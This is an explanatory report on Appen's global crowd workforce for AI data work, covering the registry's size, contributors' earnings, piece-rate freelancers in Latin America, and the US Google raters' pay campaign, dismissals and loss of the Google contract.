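# Appen's crowd workforce: scale, geography, pay and working conditions

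## How the crowd was built and what "over one million" counts

Appen is an Australian company that sells data for building and testing artificial intelligence (AI). Its largest customers are technology companies, which buy material that people have to make or check by hand, such as recorded speech, labelled photographs and judgments of whether a search engine returned the right page. To produce it, Appen keeps a register of people around the world who mostly work from home. It calls them its crowd, and since the end of 2017 it has said they number more than one million.

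### The work and the workers

Much of the work is rating the quality of search results, advertisements or chatbot answers against written guidelines. Appen's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes a project for Cohere, which builds language models for businesses. Workers compared pairs of answers from Cohere's model and picked the better one, weighing usefulness, safety, tone and whether the answer followed the instructions. Cohere then used those preferences to train the model further. Search rating is an older line of work, and Appen's *2020 Annual Report* (2021) counts 931 million "relevance judgements" for that year, each roughly one rating of how well a result fits what someone was looking for.

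An annotator labels images, text, audio or video so that a model can learn from them. For Nearmap, an aerial photography firm, annotators mark and check structures in three-dimensional images. The Nearmap team grew from 5 people in 2019 to more than 180 in 2025, with a minimum commitment of 180,000 hours a year. The Cohere project took a little over 2,400 hours in twelve weeks, equivalent to about five people working full time. *AI Training Data & Human Data for AI Models*, Appen's home page in 2026, also lists newer products, including experts' step-by-step reasoning, records of software agents carrying out tasks, and labelled laser scans for robots.

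Three groups of people have done this work, and the law treats them differently. Freelancers, by far the largest group, register on a website, apply for projects and sign what Appen calls an independent contractor agreement in its modern slavery statement for 2025. Contractors normally have no right to paid leave, sick pay or notice. Appen calls these freelancers "contributors", a term that covers everyone on the register, including people who currently have no work.

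Some raters in the United States were part-time employees of RaterLabs, an Appen subsidiary, which hired them to rate Google's results. As employees, they had rights under American employment law that contractors lack.

The on-site workers are employees too, and work at an Appen office. The best-documented site is in Imus, near Manila, which had about 1,400 data workers in September 2024, according to Fairwork (2025). Fairwork is a research project based at the Oxford Internet Institute and the WZB Berlin Social Science Center that scores companies on labour standards. Philippine labour law covers the Imus workers, but their contracts last only as long as a client's project.

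### From speech data to a million names

The linguist Julie Vonwiller founded Appen in Sydney in 1996. It began with data for speech recognition and, by its own timeline, started evaluating search results in 2003. In 2011 it merged with the Butler Hill Group, an American firm started in 1993 by Lisa Braden-Harder, who had worked on grammar checking at IBM. She ran the combined company until 2015, the year it listed on the Australian Securities Exchange.

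In 2017 Nicki Bourlioufas, writing for the investment news site FNArena, described Appen's crowd as about 400,000 people working largely from home in 130 countries. Appen also gave a figure of "over 400,000" in its press release on the US$80 million purchase of Leapforce, a Silicon Valley company that specialised in rating search results. In its filing on the purchase, Appen said that Leapforce drew its home workers "from a database of over 800,000" in more than 35 locations. The sale closed on 7 December 2017 and, as the trade publication Slator noted, more than doubled Appen's base of freelancers. In the slides for its 2017 results, Appen claimed a crowd of "over 1,000,000", with a footnote explaining that the figure included Leapforce's people.

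Appen therefore acquired most of the million in one transaction, by buying Leapforce's database. The two companies' databases add up to 1.2 million entries; rounding, or people who had signed up with both firms, could explain the difference. These counts can also overstate the active workforce, since people can stay in a database long after they stop logging in. Leapforce expected revenue of US$58 million for 2017, or US$72.50 for each of its 800,000 entries.

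Appen's next large purchase did not change the stated size of its crowd. In March 2019 it bought Figure Eight, a San Francisco company formerly called CrowdFlower, whose software distributed small labelling jobs to people online. Mark Brayan, then Appen's chief executive, credited Figure Eight's annotation platform with helping to bring in new customers and projects in 2020, but the crowd figure at the end of that year was still "1 million+".

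The stated size of the crowd has stayed at over one million since then, while the business has shrunk. Revenue fell by two-fifths, from US$388.5 million in 2022, according to Appen's *2022 Annual Report* (2023), to US$230.8 million in 2025. Appen (2026) then reported that first-quarter revenue at Appen Global, the division outside China, had fallen by 37% from a year earlier, to $19.9 million. On 27 August 2026 Appen (2026) still described a crowd of more than one million. The counts of countries and languages rose, however, most sharply between the 2022 report and Appen's modern slavery statement for 2024.

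| Date | People | Countries | Languages | Company document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2017, before Leapforce | over 400,000 | not given | over 180 | Appen, press release |
| End of 2017, with Leapforce | over 1,000,000 | over 130 | 180 | Appen, results slides |
| End of 2020 | over 1 million | over 170 | 235 | Appen, annual report |
| End of 2022 | over 1 million | over 170 | over 235 | Appen, annual report |
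| 2024 | over 1 million | over 200, with territories | 500 | Appen, modern slavery statement |
| 2025 | over 1 million | over 200, with territories | 500 | Appen, modern slavery statement |
| August 2026 | over 1 million | over 200, with territories | over 500 | Appen, half-year report |

### Registered, connected, paid

Appen's count of over one million stayed the same while its revenue fell by two-fifths, so it cannot reflect how many people had work. Appen has occasionally published figures that come closer. The most useful is in its 2022 annual report, which says the company paid between 50,000 and 100,000 contributors a month, or 5 to 10 per cent of a million, through Appen Connect, the platform that then handled recruitment and payment. The figure leaves out the separate platform Appen ran in China, and because different people work in different months, the number paid at some point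 in the year must have been higher. Even if Appen had given all its 2022 revenue, including revenue from China, to the people it paid through Appen Connect, they would have averaged only $324 to $648 a month.

For 2025, Appen used a vaguer measure. It wrote that it had "connected hundreds of thousands of contributors" with projects but didn't define "connected", which might mean that these people earned money or only that they joined a project.

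Appen's accounts imply that its registered contributors earned at most about $142 each, on average, in 2024. Appen's revenue that year was $234.3 million, and it again claimed more than one million contractors in its *Annual Report* (2025). Crowd expenses were 60.7% of revenue, or about $142 million, and they include the cost of Appen's own staff who work directly on projects.

Most of the million people on the register must have earned little or nothing in 2024, because the total shared among them was $142 million. No more than 142,000 people can have earned $1,000 or more, and at least half earned less than $285. If some people earned much more than $1,000, even fewer can have reached that amount. For example, a contributor who worked steadily and made $5,000 received as much as 35 people would have at the average.

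The same calculation for 2025 gives $138 per person. If "hundreds of thousands" means at least 200,000 people, and all the money went to them, they earned an average of no more than about $690 each for the year.

Even dormant accounts are useful to Appen, because it can staff a project quickly if it already has speakers of the language on file. In 2025 its customers ran language-model projects in more than 70 languages. Appen has sold the crowd as "on-demand access" to a pool of labour. But going by the 2022 figures, the million is ten to twenty times the number of people who have work from Appen in a typical month.

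Some idle contributors will have lost interest or found something better, but others want work and cannot get it. Appen asks contributors how likely they are to recommend it and turns the answers into a score between −100 and +100. In 2025 the score fell from 33 to 22, which the company attributed mainly to the availability of projects and the stability of earnings.

Appen evidently has better data than it publishes. It used the hours contributors worked, among other inputs, to estimate the carbon emissions of its suppliers and crowd in 2025. The emissions table shows the combined total of 9,979 tonnes but not the hours.

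### Where the workers are

Appen's annual reports give the number of countries its contributors live in, but not how many live in each. Appen comes closest in the 2025 report, where it says "a significant portion" of them live in emerging markets. The published totals are equally consistent with an even spread and with 300,000 people registered in one country and a handful in most others.

Appen marks both the country and the language count "self-reported", which probably means that contributors entered these details themselves. The country count also includes territories, which may explain part of the rise from 170. A figure above 200 depends on them, since the United Nations has only 193 member states. Older totals remain on the company's website. Appen's *Environment, social, and governance* page lists 130 countries and 180 languages, while its *Global Crowd* page lists 170 and 235, along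 with the "70,000 locations" that Appen (2021) already cited in its half-year report.

It is unclear whether the one million includes people who have registered only in China, where Appen's Chinese division recruits through its own platforms. In 2022 Appen described the Chinese platform as completely standalone, although contributors elsewhere could opt in to work on it. The division brought in $102.9 million in 2025, or 45% of Appen's revenue. If the count excludes people registered only in China, leaving out the division's revenue as well lowers 2025 revenue per contributor from $231 to $128.

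The on-site operations are easier to locate. Fairwork found publicly listed locations in Vietnam, China, Malaysia, India and the Philippines. Appen also advertises secure facilities in the Philippines, China and the United Kingdom for customers with sensitive data. Its electricity use gives a rough idea of the relative size of its operations. In 2025 its premises in China, Japan and Vietnam together used 1,950 megawatt-hours and those in the Philippines 1,182, compared with 127 in India and 70 in the United States and Canada. Appen lists its facilities in the Philippines, China, India and "potentially Vietnam" as having a higher risk of modern slavery, though it considers its actual exposure minimal. In the statement for 2024, it reported finding and dealing with one possible case but did not say where.

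Appen's staff count probably leaves out most of these workers. The company reported 1,185 employees at the end of 2025, 988 of them in the Asia-Pacific region outside Australia and New Zealand. A year earlier it reported 1,171 worldwide, fewer than the number of data workers Fairwork had counted at Imus alone in September 2024. Appen also records the cost of "direct project workers" under crowd expenses, separately from the cost of its other employees.

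## Paid by the task: freelancers around the world from 2016

Appen's freelancers had no guaranteed hours or income. Until August 2024, when the company moved them to a new platform, they got work in two main ways. Some joined a project, such as rating advertisements for a social network, and reported their hours each month. Others picked short tasks from an online queue and earned a piece rate, a fixed amount for each completed unit however long it took. The best-documented queue worker is Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan living in Colombia, whom five news organisations interviewed between 2022 and 2025.

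### From registration to payment

Registering with Appen only allowed people to apply for work. To join a project, they typically had to send a CV in English and pass tests, also in English, on the project's guidelines. *O chão de fábrica (brasileiro) da inteligência artificial* (Grohmann and Araújo, 2021) reports this for Brazilians working for Appen and its competitor Lionbridge. Between February and April 2020, the researchers interviewed 16 workers, collected questionnaires from 15 more and followed workers' groups on Facebook and WhatsApp. One man in a Facebook group wrote that he couldn't be the only person who kept getting rejected. Others got through with Google Translate but disagreed about whether this was safe. One warned that people could lose their contract for it after six months, and another replied that they had always used it without problems.

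The largest Facebook group for Brazilians at Appen had about 4,000 members. On LinkedIn, 776 Brazilians listed Appen as their employer, second only to Americans and ahead of Filipinos, Indonesians and Indians. That ranking depends on who uses LinkedIn, so it is a weak guide to where Appen's freelancers live.

*Project Coffee*, an undated Appen advertisement for data labellers in Colombia, lists the qualification steps for one project. Applicants sign confidentiality documents, take an English test with a spoken part, and verify their identity and location. Appen estimates that this takes less than an hour. It often paid nothing for qualification, so people who failed, or who passed but got no tasks, could lose that time. Appen asks for "up to 20 hours per week" but promises no minimum.

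According to MIT Technology Review's *How the AI Industry Profits from Catastrophe* (2022), each task in Fuentes's queue showed a title, an anonymous client number, the number of units and the pay per unit, usually a few cents. Appen sorted accounts into four levels, and people had to work to a consistent standard on levels 0 and 1 to reach the jobs on levels 2 and 3. Over time the lower-level tasks nearly disappeared, and new accounts earned almost nothing. Some people bought established accounts on an underground market, knowing that Appen might shut them down. Appen said in 2022 that it had moved away from the levels, though its projects still required specific qualifications.

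Appen chose which tasks to show each worker using signals that included location, speed and proficiency. Once a task appeared, the first people to click on it got the work, and Fuentes said she had only seconds to claim a good one. She installed a browser extension that sounded an alarm when a task arrived, and left it on loud while she slept. After missing a $100 task while out for a walk, she walked only on weekends, since clients usually posted work during their own office hours.

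Fuentes and other Venezuelans got around the individual queues by sharing links to tasks. Whoever saw a task sent its web address to the group, and anyone who clicked in time could work on it, even if Appen had never offered it to them. But each task had a limited number of units, which ran out faster when several members worked on it at once. By 2025 Fuentes belonged to a WhatsApp group of 20 people who took turns watching for work, including at night.

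Fuentes could withdraw her earnings only once they reached $10, which took 200 tasks at 5 cents each. While she lived in Venezuela, she then had to change the money on a black market full of scams and high commissions. In Colombia she could use PayPal. Brazilians at Appen received their money through Payoneer, a payment company that charged $3 per withdrawal, or 30% of a $10 payout. Daiana, a 25-year-old dentistry student whom Grohmann and Araújo interviewed, let her earnings build up to pay the fee less often.

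### What workers could not see

The client numbers hid who had ordered the work. When Fuentes showed reporters a task involving a social media platform, Appen spokesperson Christina Golden said the company could punish Fuentes if the story named the client. MIT Technology Review left the name out.

Anonymity also made it hard to find out what a client wanted. One task showed Fuentes a satellite image of forest with the labels "tree" and "not trees", and no instructions. The system rejected every answer she tried, and she concluded that the client wanted every tree, probably thousands, outlined separately. In another task, an assessment that could have led to better-paid content moderation, she had to judge videos that would not load. She didn't report the fault because past dealings with Appen's support staff had convinced her it wasn't worth the trouble.

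Fuentes could see how many units a task contained, but not what would come next or why work had stopped, so she couldn't tell a slow week from a lasting decline. If she left the computer, she risked missing one of the few good tasks. In *Life of a Latin American Data Worker*, the text accompanying her animated film, Fuentes (2024) wrote that she and her colleagues had to be available full time for tasks that came at random and sometimes did not come for weeks.

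### Fuentes's income

Fuentes joined Appen around 2016, while she was studying oil and gas engineering in Venezuela. Friends had told her that "this one actually pays". She did tasks between stretches of work on her thesis, using a laptop from a government scheme for schoolchildren, and saved $10 to $15 a week. Hyperinflation then wiped out the value of the salary an oil company had offered her, and in early 2019 she and her husband moved to Colombia with enough money for a week's groceries.

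She found work in call centres, but soon fell ill with acute diabetes and spent five days in hospital. Appen became her full-time work because she could do it at home while following her treatment. It paid about as much as the call centre had. She bought a more powerful computer to label laser scans for self-driving cars, and quickly earned back the cost. In this period she averaged $70 a week, or about $300 a month.

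Fuentes said the queue had once held work around the clock, but soon after the pandemic began it was often empty. By 2022 she earned nothing in some weeks and $6 to $8 in others, which was too little to withdraw. Occasionally a well-paid task brought her $300 in a few hours. These tasks made her average income tolerable, but they also kept her at the computer.

Medina (2023), in *Venezuelan migrants paid incredibly low wages to train generative AI algorithms*, reported for the Spanish newspaper El País that Fuentes made $200 to $300 a month, including earnings from other sites such as Toloka and Hive Micro. Later in 2023, the magazine Wired reported that she made about $280 in a month with enough tasks.

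| Period | Circumstances | Reported earnings | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2019 | Student in Venezuela, working part time | $10–15 saved a week | MIT Technology Review |
| From 2019 | Full time in Colombia, plentiful tasks | $70 a week on average | MIT Technology Review |
| 2022 | Poor weeks | $0–8 a week | MIT Technology Review |
| 2022 | Rare well-paid task | $300 in a few hours | MIT Technology Review |
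| 2023 | Appen and other sites together | $200–300 a month | Medina |
| 2023 | Month with enough tasks | about $280 | Wired |

Both 2023 articles compared Fuentes's income with Colombia's monthly minimum wage, which El País gave as $209 and Wired as $285. The El País figure was probably out of date. It matches the 2022 minimum of 1 million pesos at about 4,800 pesos to the dollar, the rate near the end of that year. The 2023 minimum of 1.16 million pesos comes to $283 at about 4,100 pesos to the dollar, roughly the rate in the middle of 2023. Fuentes's income from all platforms ranged from 30% below Wired's figure to 5% above it. An employee on the minimum wage would also have had paid leave and sick pay.

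### What an hour was worth

Wired reported that Fuentes's tasks paid between 2.2 and 50 cents each, and that she typically earned $1 for an hour and a half of work. That is about 67 cents an hour.

At 67 cents an hour, earning $280 would take 420 hours, or 14 hours a day for 30 days. Her full months must have included better-paid work, unless she worked such long hours. If she worked 40 hours a week, $280 a month would come to about $1.62 an hour.

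These rates can leave out the time people spend looking for work. Wired gave an example of someone who needed five or six hours at the computer to complete one paid hour, worth $2. That works out to 33 to 40 cents for each hour at the computer.

Unpaid time may explain much of the difference between workers' accounts of their pay and Appen's. Wilson Pang, then the company's chief technology officer, told MIT Technology Review that Appen adjusted its pay per task to the minimum wage where each worker lived. A minimum wage of $285 a month is about $1.37 an hour for a 48-hour week. A task that paid $2 for an hour's work would exceed that, but a worker who spent another four or five hours finding the task would earn less than a third of the minimum per hour. Fuentes typically earned 67 cents an hour, about half the minimum.

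Appen told Wired that it had to balance its clients' need for speed against contributors' need for steady work. Clients get their data sooner when many people are waiting and tasks go to whoever comes first. Keeping people waiting costs Appen little, since it pays them only for the units they complete.

### Why the work grew scarcer

MIT Technology Review linked the emptier queues to the number of people joining. Well-educated Venezuelans with internet access had turned to data work as their economy collapsed, and some families made it their full-time occupation. *Characterizing the Global Crowd Workforce* (2018) reports a survey of workers in ten countries on CrowdFlower, the platform that became Figure Eight before Appen bought it. Between the survey's two rounds, the share of Venezuelan respondents who spent more than 40 hours a week on the platform rose from 9.6% to 19.5%, the highest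 of any country surveyed.

By 2025 workers and researchers were also blaming generative AI for making online jobs scarce and poorly paid, according to Rest of World's *Venezuelan migrants relied on clickwork to survive. Now AI is replacing them*. Fuentes reported fewer tasks every year. In an interview also quoted in *Venezuelan AI workers* (2025), she described waiting days, weeks or even months for one to appear.

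Fuentes noticed the decline in tasks around 2020, more than two years before the release of ChatGPT, so generative AI cannot explain how it began. A growing number of workers fits that date better. Automation may well have made the decline worse later, when Appen's revenue was also falling. In either case, workers would have seen fewer tasks, with no explanation.

By October 2025 Fuentes was working on five platforms and earning 5 to 25 cents a task, according to AFP's *Gruelling low paid human work behind generative AI curtain*. Wired's range was wider, at 2.2 to 50 cents. AFP's range covers all five platforms, so it doesn't show that Appen's lowest rates had risen. It also doesn't show how long the tasks took or how many she could get.

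### Disputes over pay and accounts

When Appen suspended an account, the worker lost access to new tasks and to any earnings not yet withdrawn. Fuentes said this had happened to nearly everyone in her group at least once, and the group kept a list of client numbers to avoid because those clients graded harshly. Appen suspended Fuentes for "dishonest answers". Customer service confirmed that this was an administrative error, but she spent months sending messages in English, using Google Translate, before she got her account back. MIT Technology Review reviewed the correspondence.

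Golden said Appen received thousands of requests a day, answered them by priority and was trying to respond faster. She also said the company was seeing more fraud, including people who disguised their location to be paid a richer country's rates. The fraud gave Appen a reason to check accounts, but Fuentes's case shows that its mistakes could hurt honest workers for months.

Disputes on projects were often about hours. Appen required people to report how long they had worked each month, and workers on the platforms that Grohmann and Araújo studied said these claims could be rejected or disputed. Daiana said she sometimes accepted the platform's figure without complaint because she feared getting nothing. Tarcila, a 27-year-old law student, had to review 30 advertisements at a time on a Facebook project for Appen, but the app sometimes showed her only 15. She said Appen did not accept the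 screenshots she sent as proof. A woman in one of the online groups wrote that a fault had stopped her from rating advertisements for days, and that she had then received a message that she had not met her project's weekly requirements.

In 2022 interviews with the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, Appen workers made related complaints about missed invoices, closed support tickets, projects that never began and distressing content. Distressing content is hard for people short of money to avoid, since content moderation usually paid Fuentes more than her other tasks.

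Confidentiality agreements make it hard to tell how common such problems are. In 2025 Fuentes told AFP that a former employer had failed to pay her about $900 for three months' work after an update to its payroll software. She had signed an agreement that prevented her from naming the company, so we cannot tell whether the employer was Appen.

### What workers valued

The Brazilians mentioned flexibility more often than any other advantage. Laura, 41, could look after her six-year-old son and do the housework without giving up paid work, and Daiana rated material while watching television. Many also liked being paid in dollars. They most disliked the insecurity. Geraldo, a 50-year-old IT worker, said the money was good but that he could lose half his pay or his account if the platform marked his answers wrong. Most of the workers Grohmann and Araújo spoke to regarded the work as a secondary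 job because it did not usually pay enough to live on, though many had no other job.

Fuentes relied on it far more heavily. "I've survived because of this platform," she told MIT Technology Review, adding that other platforms had stopped paying while Appen had always been there. She could earn an income at home when illness made other jobs difficult. But she wanted the company to recognise that its workers get sick and need security and health care, and hoped it would become "a more traditional employer" within four or five years.

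## Google's raters in the United States, 2022 to 2024

Appen's raters in the United States earned an hourly wage, unlike the freelancers it paid by the task. They worked for its subsidiary RaterLabs, whose only known client was Google. In 2022 some earned as little as $10 an hour, and none could work more than 26 hours a week. Pay and hours rose in 2023 after a union campaign, but in January 2024 Google told Appen that it was ending its contract with the company.

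### The job

Google uses raters to check whether changes to its search engine have improved the results. Google says more than 10,000 people around the world do this work using the same public guidelines, for instance by comparing two sets of results side by side. Other raters judge advertisements. Michigan Public's *Google's 'Ghost Workers' are demanding to be seen by the tech giant*, a 2023 NPR report, gives the examples of confirming that a search for "carrot cake recipe" brings up relevant pages and making sure an airfare ad doesn't appear next to a story about a plane crash.

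RaterLabs employees worked at home on their own devices, and many of them needed a job they could do from home. Ed Stackhouse, a rater from North Carolina with a background in IT, told the local news site Livermore Vine that heart failure had considerably limited the work he could do outside his home. He said many colleagues had disabilities or were stay-at-home parents.

Because they worked from home, many raters went years without knowing who their colleagues were. They began meeting online in 2022 with help from the Alphabet Workers Union, which is open to both Google employees and its suppliers' workers. The union had about 1,200 members at the end of that year but no right to bargain collectively for the raters.

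### Who was responsible for their pay

In April 2019 Google announced minimum pay and benefits for people in the United States who work for it through other companies. Its *US Wages & Benefits Standards* required these suppliers to pay at least $15 an hour by January 2020. By January 2022 they also had to provide health insurance, eight paid sick days, 12 weeks of paid parental leave and $5,000 a year for tuition. But the standards cover only people with a badge for Google's buildings or access to its computer systems. Suppliers can also limit the benefits to people who average at least 30 hours a week on Google's work.

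RaterLabs employees met neither condition. The Alphabet Workers Union called the conditions loopholes in *Google broken promises* (2022), noting that raters had no Google email address and could not work more than 26 hours a week. It argued that the $15 minimum should apply to raters because their work was critical to Google's most profitable products.

Engadget's *Google's 'raters' are pushing for $15 an hour* reported a Google spokesperson's reply that raters used their own devices, could work for several companies and had no access to Google's systems. A year later, *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023) quoted Google's statement that it "is simply not the employer of any of these workers" and that suppliers determined their pay, benefits and hours.

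Google correctly said that its policy, as written, did not cover the raters. But Google wrote the policy and controlled access to its own systems, so the wording could not settle whether excluding them was fair. Jay Buchanan, a rater, said that Google and RaterLabs gave contradictory answers when workers asked who was responsible for their pay. *In Response to Worker Demands*, a CODE-CWA union press release, includes his comment and says that Appen held talks with Google before announcing a raise in December 2022. If so, Google had at least a chance to influence a decision that it attributed to its supplier.

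### From $10 to $15 an hour

Michelle Curtis, a rater from Idaho, could work up to 40 hours a week when she started. She said that in 2017 the limit fell to 26 hours and the company asked workers to take a pay cut. Boing Boing's *Google order its secretive "raters'" hours cut, so now they're going public* (2017) attributed the shorter hours to Google, but it is a brief second-hand account.

In May 2022 the raters began a petition to Prabhakar Raghavan, the Google senior vice president in charge of search and advertising. Most then earned roughly $10 to $13 an hour. Union members met RaterLabs managers on 26 October, and on 28 December the raters learned they would get $14 or $14.50 an hour, depending on experience, from 1 January 2023. The union said these were the first raises in RaterLabs's history.

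It estimated that 3,000 to 5,000 workers gained about $10 million in total. If that is a yearly figure, each worker gained $2,000 to $3,300 a year on average.

On 1 February 2023 raters from around the country brought their petition, signed by more than 600 raters, to Google's headquarters in California, where about 50 people rallied. Security asked the raters to leave the building, so Google employees left the petition at Raghavan's door. On 27 February the union announced a second raise, to $15 an hour.

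Vice's *The Invisible Workers Who Train Google’s Algorithm Fought for $15/Hr and Won* described that raise as already won and gave no start date. Alba (2023), in *Thousands of Google contractors just got a raise after union protested*, had seen the email to workers, which said the raise would take effect by the end of 2023.

The later date is right, because Stackhouse (2023) said in a press statement on 13 September, *Statement from Ed Stackhouse*, that he was still earning $14.50. Even if Appen met its deadline, raters could have earned $15 for at most about six months before Google's projects ended in March 2024.

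### Why 30 hours mattered

A couple of weeks after the news of the second raise, Appen told raters that they could work up to 29 hours a week. At 30 hours, they would have met the hours requirement in Google's contractor policy. An average of 30 hours would also have made them full-time under the Affordable Care Act, the main US health insurance law. Employers with at least 50 full-time workers, or the equivalent in part-timers, risk a penalty if they don't offer their full-time staff affordable insurance, but they don't have to offer it to part-timers.

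Teresa Partain, a rater from Kansas, told NPR that her colleagues would gladly work 30 hours to get benefits. One more hour could have brought them under the health law, but not under Google's standard, because they would still have had no badge or system access. The cap was just below 30 hours, which suggests it was meant to avoid benefits, but Appen has not confirmed this and did not respond to NPR's questions.

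The cap on hours also limited how much a raise could add to a rater's yearly earnings. The table shows the most a rater could earn in a year by working the maximum hours every week.

| Terms | Hourly pay | Weekly cap | Yearly maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, lowest rate | $10 | 26 hours | $13,520 |
| From January 2023 | $14–14.50 | 26 hours | $18,928–19,604 |
| After the cap rose in 2023 | $14–14.50 | 29 hours | $21,112–21,866 |
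| Promised by the end of 2023 | $15 | 29 hours | $22,620 |

The maximum therefore rose by two-thirds, mostly because of the higher hourly rate. These amounts are before tax and assume no time off for illness or holidays. Raters had no paid sick leave, so a week off sick could cost someone on $15 an hour up to $435.

Appen's accounts suggest that many raters earned well below the maximum. According to Appen's *Customer update and FY23 preliminary results* (2024), the company received $82.8 million in revenue from Google in 2023 and spent 74% of it, or about $61 million, on crowd expenses, which probably include the raters' wages. Even if all that money had gone to American raters, 5,000 of them would have averaged about $12,300 for the year, and 3,000 about $20,400. The contract was global, so the Americans' share was presumably smaller.

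Appen also had little room to raise pay on its own. It kept about $21.5 million of Google's money after crowd expenses, and the whole company made an underlying loss of $20.4 million before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. The union valued the January raise at $10 million. A much larger raise would probably have required Google to pay Appen more, which supports the union's decision to direct its campaign at Google.

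### Rating Bard

Google released its chatbot Bard to the public in March 2023, four months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Contract workers had started getting AI-related tasks as early as January. Alba interviewed six of them, from suppliers that included Appen and Accenture. The workers now had to read whole answers and judge how helpful each one was, using criteria such as whether it was specific, up to date and coherent. One Appen employee compared two answers about Florida's ban on gender-affirming care.

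Raters had as little as three minutes to check an answer, according to documents that Alba saw. In the Washington Post report *Raters helped train Googles AI. But after speaking out, they were fired*, Curtis said raters could have five minutes to evaluate a detailed answer about the origins of the American Civil War. Stackhouse said raters often had two or three minutes for a task that took ten to verify. He gave The Register, a technology news site, the example of a task that needed 15 minutes but allowed two. Meyer (2023) repeated that example in the Fortune article *A.I.’s exploitation of human workers could come back to bite it*.

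Stackhouse said that an automated system could lock the accounts of raters who took too long, leaving them without paid work for days or weeks. Raters could return a task that allowed too little time, but doing so too often could also get them locked out. They were therefore under pressure to work fast even though they were paid by the hour. Google disputed that AI automatically flagged people for exceeding time targets, and said Appen was responsible for performance reviews.

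Workers told Alba that they assessed answers about medication doses and state laws with minimal training and no specific expertise. One example in their instructions was about evidence for the right dose of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. Under the guidelines, they were to look for misleading content using what they already knew or a quick web search, and they did not need to do "a rigorous fact check" when judging helpfulness.

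Google replied that some of the workers who worried about accuracy may have been rating other qualities, such as tone or presentation. It also said the ratings did not directly affect its models' output and were only one of its ways to improve accuracy. Three minutes may be enough to judge tone, but the guidelines also asked raters to make sure that answers contained no inaccurate or misleading information, which is hard to do in that time when the subject is a drug dose. The workers showed that the process could miss errors, though they did not trace any particular Bard mistake to a rushed rating.

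On 15 May 2023 Stackhouse wrote to the two senators leading a hearing on the risks of AI. He said that raters often had too little time for longer answers, and that exploiting them could make the chatbot more dangerous.

### Six dismissals

On 31 May, sixteen days after the letter, Appen dismissed Stackhouse, Curtis and four other raters, citing "business conditions". The six said they had spent nearly a year pushing for better pay and conditions. In the Alphabet Workers Union's *Workers Behind Google Search & Bard Results Illegally Fired for Speaking Out* (2023), Curtis said the company was urgently recruiting at the time and asking her colleagues to work more hours. The dismissed workers had just received emails offering bonuses for longer hours on AI projects.

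On 14 June, the union filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that protects workers' right to organise. The union alleged that the six had lost their jobs for organising, and that the employer had forbidden them to discuss the dismissals publicly and threatened that wages might fall with a union. The charge named Google and Appen as joint employers, meaning that both controlled the raters' working conditions enough to share legal responsibility for them.

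Google said the matter was between the workers and Appen. On 23 June, nine days after the filing, Appen's human resources department told the six workers they would get their jobs back with back pay, according to the Alphabet Workers Union's *Huge Win for Google Workers Union* (2023).

The workers got back their jobs and lost wages without a ruling. Appen quickly reversed the dismissals and had been recruiting when it made them, so "business conditions" is hard to believe as the full explanation. But the reversal was not a legal finding of retaliation, and the board's website still listed the case, NLRB's *Google LLC and Appen as Joint Employers* (2023), as open in April 2025. A second charge, NLRB's *Google LLC and Appen as joint employers* (2024), alleged coercive workplace rules and was also open in early 2025.

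Raters had tried to hold Google jointly responsible before. Workers filed two charges against Google and Leapforce in May 2017 and withdrew both within five months, according to the NLRB dockets *Leapforce, Inc. and Google, Inc., Joint Employers* (2017) and *Leapforce Inc. and Google, Inc, Joint Employers* (2017). Engadget reported that the complaints by Leapforce workers ended in a settlement. Another worker filed a retaliation charge against Google and Appen in March 2019 and withdrew it less than two weeks later, according to NLRB (2019).

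On 8 April 2026, the board found that Google was a joint employer of workers at a different supplier, Accenture Flex, and ordered Google to bargain with the union. Smith (2026), in *Google Will Appeal NLRB’s Joint Employer Ruling*, reported that Google planned to appeal and still maintained that it was not their employer. The decision helps the union's general argument, but it did not cover the Appen raters.

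### The end of the Google contract

Google notified Appen on Saturday 20 January 2024 that it was ending their contract and that all projects would stop by 19 March. Two days later, Appen told the Australian stock exchange that it had not known about the decision beforehand, and that Google had made it as part of a "strategic review process". Google provided 30% of Appen's $273 million revenue in 2023.

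Appen's notice to investors did not give the number of raters affected or any plans for them. The Alphabet Workers Union's *Appen Contractors Speak Out Against Contract Cancellation* (2024) put the number at 2,000 or more in the United States and Canada, and said they would lose their jobs without severance pay. The union had estimated 3,000 to 5,000 a year earlier, but the 2024 figure is a minimum, so it does not show that the workforce had shrunk. Many of these raters were ill or disabled, cared for relatives at home, or lived in places with few better-paid jobs, so they could not easily find other work.

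Google still used human raters, and said it worked with about 16,000 external search raters, according to MediaPost's *Google Cancels Contract With Search Quality Rating And AI Data Company*. A year later another supplier, GlobalLogic, managed around 1,800 people who rated and labelled material for Google's AI products. It is unclear how many had come from Appen. Fortune (2025) reported that the union had filed a complaint against GlobalLogic too, alleging that it had illegally restricted workers from discussing their pay and fired one for starting such conversations.

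## The new platform and outside assessments, 2024 to 2026

In August 2024 Appen moved its freelancers to a new platform, CrowdGen, and some of them soon complained of late pay and unexplained suspensions. Fairwork was already studying the company and published two ratings in 2025. It gave Appen 3 out of 10 for its freelance work and 4 out of 10 for its site in Imus, Philippines.

### Alejandra and the move to CrowdGen

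Fairwork (2025), which rates 16 online work platforms, describes one freelancer, a woman in Peru whom it calls Alejandra. She found Appen through LinkedIn after the pandemic ended the performing arts project she had worked on, and Appen became her main source of income. She spent six to nine hours on it every weekday, including unpaid training and qualification, and similar hours at weekends if tasks appeared.

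Alejandra aimed to earn $10 to $15 a day, or $1.11 to $2.50 an hour over her usual six to nine hours. Some days she made only $1 or $3, which is 11 to 50 cents an hour if she worked those same hours. As in Fuentes's queue, tasks went to whoever claimed them first, and they were often gone by the time she reached her computer. Sometimes the day's first tasks came at 6 p.m., when she had planned to stop. She sometimes worked past 2 a.m.

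In April 2023 Alejandra tore a retina and needed laser surgery, which cost $300, almost a month's basic salary in Peru. She could afford only one session, and her parents helped with two more. She then couldn't work for two months and earned nothing. She also had back pain and eye strain, which she associated with long hours at the screen, but Fairwork does not establish what caused the tear.

She said that before the move to CrowdGen, Appen had paid her on time and its support staff had answered her. Afterwards she could no longer see reports on her earnings or work quality. Her pay was late, and she waited another two weeks for it after contacting support, which sent automated replies.

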